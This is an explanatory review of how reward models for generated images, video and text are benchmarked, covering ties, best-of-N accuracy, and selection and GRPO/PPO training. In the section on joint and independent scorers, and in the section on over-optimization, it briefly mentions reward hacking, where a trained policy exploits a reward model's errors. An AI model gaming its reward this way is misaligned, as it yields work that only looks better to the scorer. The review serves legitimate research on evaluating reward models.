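In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared videos on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Visual quality covers whatever a still frame can show, such as sharpness and detail. Motion quality covers stability between frames, smoothness and whether movement follows physical laws, and a nearly motionless video loses marks for it. Match to the prompt covers the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement.

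Suppose the request is "A man making tea knocks a spoon off the counter." Video P looks beautiful but no spoon falls, while in video Q the spoon falls but the picture is slightly blurred. The table gives invented ratings out of 10, with physical plausibility rated separately.

| Quality | Video P | Video Q |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 4 | 9 |
| Visual quality | 9 | 6 |
| Smoothness of motion | 8 | 7 |
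| Physical plausibility | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.25 |

Q wins overall, even though P looks better and moves more smoothly. Doubling the weight of visual quality reverses the result, giving P 7.4 and Q 7.0. If the record is only "Q preferred", without the ratings or weights, a reward model trained on it could learn to score blurry videos higher.

Real generators show the same conflict. Liu and colleagues steered a generator toward visual and motion quality alone, then used their own reward model, VideoReward, to compare its videos with those from the unsteered version. The steered videos scored higher on motion in 93% of comparisons but higher on matching the prompt in only 27%.

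Researchers who want a single score have to choose a weight for each quality. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether generated events unfold plausibly, gives reasoning a weight of 0.4 and temporal consistency and aesthetics 0.3 each. Others judge each quality separately. For *OneReward* (2025), annotators looked at four images and picked the best and the worst for each quality. Those two choices determine the preferred image in five of the six possible pairs, and the best pick is the label needed to measure best-of-4 accuracy.

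### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent test for generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: creating images from text, editing images, producing sequences of text and images (such as illustrated stories), and solving visual problems. In the last task, the candidates are written solutions, some of which include images.

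For the three generation tasks, nine vision-language models first compared every pair in both orders. The researchers dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts (17 or more) agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers removed pairs whose ratings varied widely, fell near the middle of the scale or had no majority, and kept about half.

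The table gives pairwise accuracy for five judges. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately, so a judge that always picked the first candidate would score 50%.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Text and images | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
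| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro scores between 74% and 76% on the three generation tasks. The paper's headline range for the model is 75–80%, with the top score coming from visual reasoning.

Human annotators agreed on 95.6% of the same pairs, but the researchers had already removed the half of the original pairs that divided annotators. If annotators had agreed on only 60% of the removed pairs, their agreement on all the pairs would be about 78%. The 95.6% figure therefore overestimates how often people agree about generated images in general. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people is still real, because it was measured on pairs that people find clear.

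The filter may also affect the judges' ranking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine models used to filter out easy pairs, but Gemini 3 Pro was not. Dropping pairs on which those nine agreed probably removed slightly more of their correct verdicts than of Gemini 3 Pro's.

Dedicated reward models do worse than the leading general models. On text-to-image tasks, ImageReward scores 54.0%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. Training on preferences helps, since HPSv3's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 50.4%. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suggest that some reward models learned from the output of older generators and transfer poorly to newer ones.

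Judges are less accurate when both images come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro gets 79.7% of text-to-image pairs right when the images come from different generators and 70.4% when they come from the same one. Under Luce's rule, a judge with those accuracies would pick the best of four images 57% and 44% of the time, respectively. The same-generator test is closer to best-of-N sampling, although the filter made both sets of pairs harder than a random selection would be. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) argues that tests for image editing should also compare outputs of a single model, because reinforcement learning does.

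Judges can also favour a response just because it contains an image. In the visual reasoning task, when one solution was text-only and the other had images, GPT-5 was right 88% of the time if the better solution had images, but only 39% of the time if it didn't.

### VideoGen-RewardBench and ties

Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench from 4,923 videos that 12 generators made for 420 prompts. The videos last four to six seconds. Three annotators compared each of 26,457 pairs on visual quality, motion quality, match to the prompt and overall quality. On each criterion, they could prefer either video or call a tie, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

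Allowing ties means annotators don't have to make arbitrary choices, but it complicates scoring. Suppose annotators call 20 of 100 pairs ties, and a judge agrees with them on 60 of the other 80. The judge scores 75% if the researchers exclude ties, but 60% if they include ties and the judge never declares one.

A judge that scores each video can declare a tie whenever two scores are close. Suppose a threshold makes it declare 15 ties. Eight match human ties and five replace correct verdicts, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. Liu and colleagues try every threshold and report the highest accuracy. This slightly inflates the result, because they choose the threshold using the test answers.

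The table gives their results for overall quality and motion quality. VideoScore, LiFT and VisionReward are earlier reward models for generated video.

| Judge | Overall, without ties | Overall, with ties | Motion, without ties | Motion, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.3% | 41.9% | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| VideoScore | 50.2% | 41.8% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| LiFT | 57.3% | 39.1% | 54.9% | 59.0% |
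| VisionReward | 67.6% | 56.8% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| VideoReward | 73.6% | 61.3% | 74.7% | 66.0% |

Random scores reach 59.1% accuracy on motion when ties count. If people call a share $t$ of pairs ties, a judge with random scores gets $(1-t)/2$ right by never declaring a tie and $t$ right by always declaring one. The threshold search picks whichever is larger. Since $(1-t)/2$ cannot exceed 50%, people must have called about 59% of the motion pairs ties. VisionReward's 59.0% is therefore no better than calling every pair a tie, even though it has some ability to pick the better video when people see a difference.

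Papers also handle ties differently. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports that ImageReward scores 31.6% on visual quality with ties included. In Liu and colleagues' results, random scores reach 47.4% on the same measure, so the two papers probably use different rules.

VideoReward learned from ties as well as wins. Liu and colleagues trained it with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the chance that people prefer video A to video B is

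$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

The chance of preferring B has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting $\theta$ to 1 gives the ordinary formula. Liu and colleagues set it to 5, so two videos with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie, and a video that scores 3 points higher has an 80% chance of winning. On visual quality, this raised accuracy with ties from 52.3% to 60.5%, while accuracy without ties fell slightly, from 77.1% to 76.3%.

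### A score made from yes/no questions

VisionReward builds its score from 64 yes/no questions about a video. The model answers each one, a program converts "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0, and the score is a weighted average of the answers. With answers $a_i$ and weights $w_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a short version has four questions about the tea videos:

| Question | Weight | Video P | Video Q |
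|---|---|---|---|
| Does a spoon fall? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is the picture sharp? | 2 | Yes | No |
| Is the movement smooth? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Do objects keep their shape? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.57 | 0.71 |

A person can see that Q won because of the spoon, and can change the weights if sharpness matters more. But a yes/no answer can't distinguish a slightly blurred picture from a badly blurred one. Two similar videos may get the same 64 answers and therefore the same score.

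Li and colleagues found that VisionReward tied on 21% of the pairs in their benchmark and LiFT tied on 61%. VisionReward averages 58.0% and ranks seventh among nine reward models if its ties count as errors, but it averages 71.3% and ranks second if they are excluded.

Vision-language models that rate videos with a single digit also produce many ties. Qwen3-VL-8B gave both videos the same score in about half of a sample of pairs. Li and colleagues reduced this to under 1% by averaging the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model gives a 60% chance to 7 and 40% to 8, the score becomes 7.4 instead of 7.

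Liu and colleagues used VisionReward's single final score to judge every quality, including motion, which may partly explain the model's low accuracy on motion. A fairer test would score each quality using only the questions relevant to it.

### Pairs that differ in one property

Videos from two generators usually differ in many ways at once, so a correct choice doesn't show which differences the judge relied on. Li and colleagues trained a simple predictor on VideoGen-RewardBench that was given the generator of each video but not the video. In their tests, it predicted 77.4% of human preferences, compared with 73.2% for VideoReward and 77.5% for the best reward model.

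Li and colleagues built IsoVRBench to separate these differences. For five of its eight kinds of pair, they started with a generated video and changed one thing, such as the order of its frames or a detail of the prompt. The other three kinds use a weaker generator, which may change several qualities at once. The original video counts as better, so the 8,000 pairs need no individual labels. People checked 45 pairs of each kind. The table shows three kinds of change, with a judge's ties counted as errors.

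| Judge | Segments shuffled | Prompt detail changed | Weaker generator (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 74.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 71.4% | 85.5% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 78.0% | 89.6% |
| VisionReward | 27.7% | 66.2% | 86.3% |
| People | 100% | 98% | 98% |

PickScore is an image model that scores frames separately, so it cannot directly judge their order. It still has the highest average on the three kinds of pair that involve a weaker generator. A judge can therefore do well on comparisons between generators without following events over time.

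The shuffled pairs are some of the clearest evidence that judges struggle to assess how a video unfolds over time. Both videos in a pair contain the same frames, so differences in picture quality can't explain the verdict, and people found the changes obvious. Ties lower VisionReward's accuracy to 27.7%, but it scores only 47.4% without them. Giving judges more frames raised average accuracy on these pairs by just 1.5 points.

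Judges can learn to spot shuffled videos, since training on them raised accuracy to 85–90% on new prompts. But shuffling six segments creates sudden jumps where they meet, and a model could learn to detect the jumps without understanding the order of events. A video in which milk goes into the cup before water, with no visible cuts, would be a stricter test.

### What best-of-N accuracy would add

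Pairwise tests are still the most common, even when researchers collect larger groups of images or videos. *WorldReasonBench* ranks eight videos per case for its reward benchmark, then converts the rankings into about 6,000 pairs. *VEFX-Bench* (2026) groups edits of the same video but reports pairwise accuracy, with a best score of 87.2%. *TIT-Score* (2025) has 13 images per prompt, but its main measure is also pairwise accuracy, reported alongside measures of the whole ranking.

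*EditReward* (2025) comes closer to a four-way test. Its benchmark includes groups of three and four edited images but, like Acc+, gives a judge credit only if it orders every pair correctly.

Best-of-N accuracy would give less credit than pairwise accuracy does to a judge that only recognizes the better generators. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the generator Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons. By Luce's rule, a judge that always chose Kling 1.5's video would pick the best of all 12 only about 28% of the time.

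The ranking of judges could also change with the number of candidates. *FIRM-Video* (2026) used its own judge and Qwen3-VL-8B to select generated videos, then scored the selections automatically. Its own judge was slightly behind with two candidates but ahead with four or more, and led by 0.33 points with 16. These scores measure the quality of the selected video, not how often the judge picked the one people ranked first.

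Researchers could calculate best-of-4 accuracy from VideoGen-RewardBench without collecting new votes. Its 12 generators and 420 prompts allow at most 27,720 same-prompt pairs of videos, and the benchmark has labels for 26,457 of them (95%), so most groups of four should have all six comparisons. The test would need a rule for groups in which two videos tie for first. It would also still compare videos from different generators, so matching best-of-N sampling would require new groups of four videos from a single generator.

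## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts better selection and training

Developers test reward models to find one that will pick better answers or train better systems. On text tasks, reward models with higher benchmark scores usually pick better answers, but the scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. On video, the tests of selection and training by Wei and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues each involve only two reward models, too few to establish a correlation.

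### Best-of-16 selection on text

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on REWARDBENCH 2, their text benchmark, predict the results of best-of-N sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded the chosen answers.

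Reward models' REWARDBENCH 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average grades of their picks. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the two quantities rise together in a straight line. The researchers had checked that their prompts didn't overlap with those of common benchmarks, so repeated questions don't explain the correlation. Factuality scores correlated most strongly with selection, and mathematics scores predicted selection well in both mathematics and coding.

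A correlation across 113 reward models of very different quality doesn't show that the benchmark can distinguish between two good ones. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 reward models, which give a correlation of about 0.92. The correlation falls to about 0.66 without the three models that were deliberately made poor by training them on flipped preferences.

The result also depends on which system wrote the answers. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger systems, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a random pick is correct 94% of the time. They therefore kept the weaker system, whose answers varied more.

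For generated images, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also report a strong correlation between Multimodal RewardBench 2 scores and the results of best-of-N sampling.

### A weaker result for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker relationship. Its benchmark has 2,830 pairs of text answers of similar general quality, but only one answer in each pair meets a particular user's needs.

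Six discriminative reward models each chose among 16 answers from a small language model with half a billion parameters. A larger model graded the choices using a list of what each user wanted. The Spearman rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.26, and it was 0.37 when the researchers used the reward models for training instead.

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts a reward model's usefulness. It outperformed two earlier personalized benchmarks, which both had a correlation of 0.09 with selection. But a random ranking of six models would reach a correlation of 0.26 about one time in three, and 0.37 about one time in four. Ma and colleagues point out that each model's accuracy has a margin of only about ±3 points, because each part of the benchmark has hundreds of pairs, but more pairs can't make up for having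 only six reward models in the correlation.

### Selecting answers about video

Wei and colleagues used their two reward models, VideoDRM and VideoGRM, to choose among eight answers to each question in Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about video. They excluded questions whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, since selection can't change the result.

The exclusion makes the gains look larger than they would be on the full test. If a share $m$ of questions has both right and wrong candidates, the gain on the full test is $m$ times the gain on those questions. Wei and colleagues don't report $m$, so the last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that half the questions had both right and wrong candidates and that all eight candidates were right on another quarter.

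| Method | Accuracy on mixed questions | Share of possible gain | Accuracy on all questions (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 44.7% | 0% | 47.3% |
| VideoGRM (generative) | 54.8% | 18% | 52.4% |
| VideoDRM (discriminative) | 63.5% | 34% | 56.8% |

In this illustration, VideoDRM's gain shrinks from 18.8 points to 9.4, but its share of the possible gain doesn't depend on $m$. Every mixed question has at least one right answer, so a perfect judge would score 100% on these questions. VideoDRM achieves about a third of the possible gain from 44.7% to 100%.

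Both models also did better than having the system judge its own answers or taking the answer that most of the eight candidates gave, neither of which needs a separate reward model. However, about 4,000 of the pairs in the reward models' training data came from Video-Holmes's training questions, which differ from the test questions but pose the same kind of problem.

The gains were smaller and less even on Video-MME, a broader video test that wasn't a source of the reward models' video training data. Both reward models improved on the original system, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. VideoDRM was best at most numbers of candidates, but its accuracy dipped slightly between four and six. With eight candidates, both models were only modestly better than a majority vote, which Wei and colleagues call a limitation of their models.

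Majority voting is a strong baseline for multiple-choice questions because many candidates can give the same letter. It doesn't work directly for open-ended answers like those in MR²Bench-Video, since eight descriptions of the tea video would probably be worded differently. A reward model could therefore be more useful for open-ended answers than the Video-MME results suggest.

VideoDRM has a higher published VURB score than VideoGRM and was also better at selection on Video-Holmes. Correcting the VURB scores for guessing reverses the models' order, so it no longer matches the selection results. With only two reward models, either order could easily match those results by chance.

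### Candidates from a single system

Unlike the candidates in MR²Bench, a user's candidates usually come from one system, so they are likely to be closer in quality. This makes selection harder and leaves less to gain from it.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the quality of the candidates and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $q$ and $s$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, then the judge's pick will on average be better than a random candidate by

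$$m_N \frac{q^2}{\sqrt{q^2 + s^2}}$$

The value of $m_N$ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

| Candidates and judge | Gain with 4 candidates | Gain with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed systems, perfect judge ($q=1$, $s=0$) | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| Mixed systems, imperfect judge ($q=1$, $s=1$) | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| One system, same imperfect judge ($q=0.5$, $s=1$) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Halving the spread in quality reduces the imperfect judge's gain by more than two-thirds. A judge could therefore do well on a benchmark that includes answers from many systems and still add little when choosing among one system's answers.

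Malik and colleagues built some versions of their factuality test with all four answers from the same system and others with answers from a mixture of systems. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions had a correlation above 0.85. But every question had one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so the main difference in quality remained even when all four answers came from one system. Four ordinary answers from one system may all be accurate, or all contain the same mistake. Gemini 3 Pro did worse at judging pairs of generated images when both came from the same generator.

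Drawing candidates from one system also removes a source of bias. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight systems' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from the system they were built from, or from closely related systems, slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias can change the winner when candidates come from different systems, but it has little effect when they all come from the same system, because each receives roughly the same advantage.

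### More candidates and over-optimization

Adding candidates raises the chance that at least one is very good, but also the chance that one has a fault the reward model scores as a strength. Over-optimization means selecting so strongly for a flawed score that real quality falls.

Suppose a system's answers about videos are correct 30% of the time and plainly wrong 68% of the time. The other 2% contain a vivid invented detail, and the judge always ranks these first. Otherwise, it always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The judge picks a correct answer only if the N answers include at least one correct answer and none with an invented detail, so its success rate is $0.98^N - 0.68^N$.

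| Candidates | At least one has the invented detail | Judge picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 71% |
| 8 | 15% | 81% |
| 16 | 28% | 72% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |

With four candidates, the fault affects only 8% of questions, and the judge looks strong. With 64 candidates, selecting with the judge gives slightly worse results than accepting the first answer. A test with four candidates would barely reveal this problem, especially if the reference ranking is unreliable on more than 8% of questions.

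Quality falls at large N when a judge's biggest errors are much larger than its typical ones, or when they favour bad answers in particular. In the bell-curve model, by contrast, the judge's errors were as large as the differences in quality, but its picks still improved when the number of candidates rose from four to 16.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran text experiments with one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized harder for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. This happened with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

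There is little evidence on where the peak would be for video. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy with at most four candidates. VideoDRM's results on Video-MME dip, but Wei and colleagues attribute the dip to variation between trials, so it isn't good evidence of over-optimization.

### How GRPO uses the scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the scores of all the responses in a group. In its standard form, it converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

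$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A separate penalty keeps the policy, the system being trained, from moving too far from its starting point.

The table applies this formula to the four answers about the tea video.

| Answer | Human rank | Score | Advantage |
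|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out the spoon | 2 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| B: complete | 1 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| C: reverses milk and water | 3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| D: describes making coffee | 4 | −2.0 | −1.63 |

These scores count as an error in best-of-4 accuracy but are still a mostly sound training signal. Training on them would encourage both good answers and strongly discourage the one about coffee. Misordering A and B would matter more if the same mistake recurred across many prompts, because the policy could then learn to leave out brief events.

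### Joint and independent scorers in training

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to compare their joint scorer, which reads all four answers together, with an independent scorer. They trained the policy, Molmo2-4B, for 500 steps on a set of 50,000 open-ended prompts, sampling four responses to each. They tried several configurations of the independent scorer and report the best.

| Test | Before training | With joint scorer | With independent scorer |
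|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (win rate) | 54.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench (score) | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal (score from 0 to 6) | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The joint scorer improved the WildVision win rate by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the independent scorer. On MMHal, which tests for invented details, the independent scorer's gain was about 70% as large as the joint scorer's.

All three tests use images, and a GPT-4 judge graded the answers. On multiple-choice video tests, the policy trained with the joint scorer gained 1.8 points on EgoSchema (nine of 500 questions) and 1.0 on LongVideoBench. These results show that the policy kept its ability to answer video questions, but they are weak evidence that training with a reward model with 50.7% best-of-4 accuracy on video can improve a system's video descriptions.

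During training, the joint scorer's average score for the policy's responses rose steadily, while the independent scorer's did not. Yang and colleagues describe training with the independent scorer as unstable. A rising score can mean that the responses are improving, but it can also mean that the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. The results on separate tests are therefore better evidence of improvement than the training curve, although GPT-4's preferences could partly overlap with the joint scorer's.

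The experiment also can't show that higher best-of-4 accuracy caused the better training. The two scorers had different training losses, and only the joint scorer could compare responses directly. Yang and colleagues credit that direct comparison for the more stable training. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would have to train policies with several joint scorers of the same design but different accuracy.

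### High benchmark scores and poor training

Malik and colleagues came closer to such a test with text. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. The next table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy. Its last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other. The policy's average before PPO was 54.1.

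| Reward models | Number | REWARDBENCH 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related base model, normal labels, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same base model, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same base model, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as base model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

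Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. Training with the model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that averaged 60.2, compared with 59.8 for the model that scored 68.7. But the very poor reward models did produce worse policies, so the benchmark could identify reward models to avoid.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning averages over many judgments. If a reward model's mistakes are random, they push the policy in different directions and partly cancel out. Consistent mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, all push the same way, even if they are too rare to affect accuracy much.

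The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection but poor at training. The one with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were developed from the same original model, so even fairly closely related models can be a poor match. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting point. They found the same pattern with other text benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench.

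They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published reward model directly. Yang and colleagues built both their main reward model and their policy on Molmo2-4B. If the text result carries over to images and video, that reward model might do less well at training a policy from another model family.

### Differences between scores

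Accuracy also ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are, which can affect how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. They also showed that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. That might help explain why the choice of base model mattered so much in Malik and colleagues' experiments, although those experiments didn't test this.

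The standard training objective shows why the size of the gap matters. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Malik and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main experiments. At that setting, if a reward model scores one response 0.1 higher than another, the ideal trained policy's odds of writing the better response instead of the worse one are $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times the starting odds. If a second reward model scores the better response only 0.01 higher, the odds are about 1.2 times the starting odds. Both reward models would have the same best-of-4 accuracy and make the same choice in best-of-N sampling.

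Developers can rescale the scores, as standard GRPO does when it divides by each group's standard deviation. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 then produce the same advantages as scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. This prevents small gaps from slowing training, but it also amplifies noise. If four answers about a video are equally good and the reward model's scores differ only by chance, GRPO still reinforces one and discourages another as strongly as if the differences were real.
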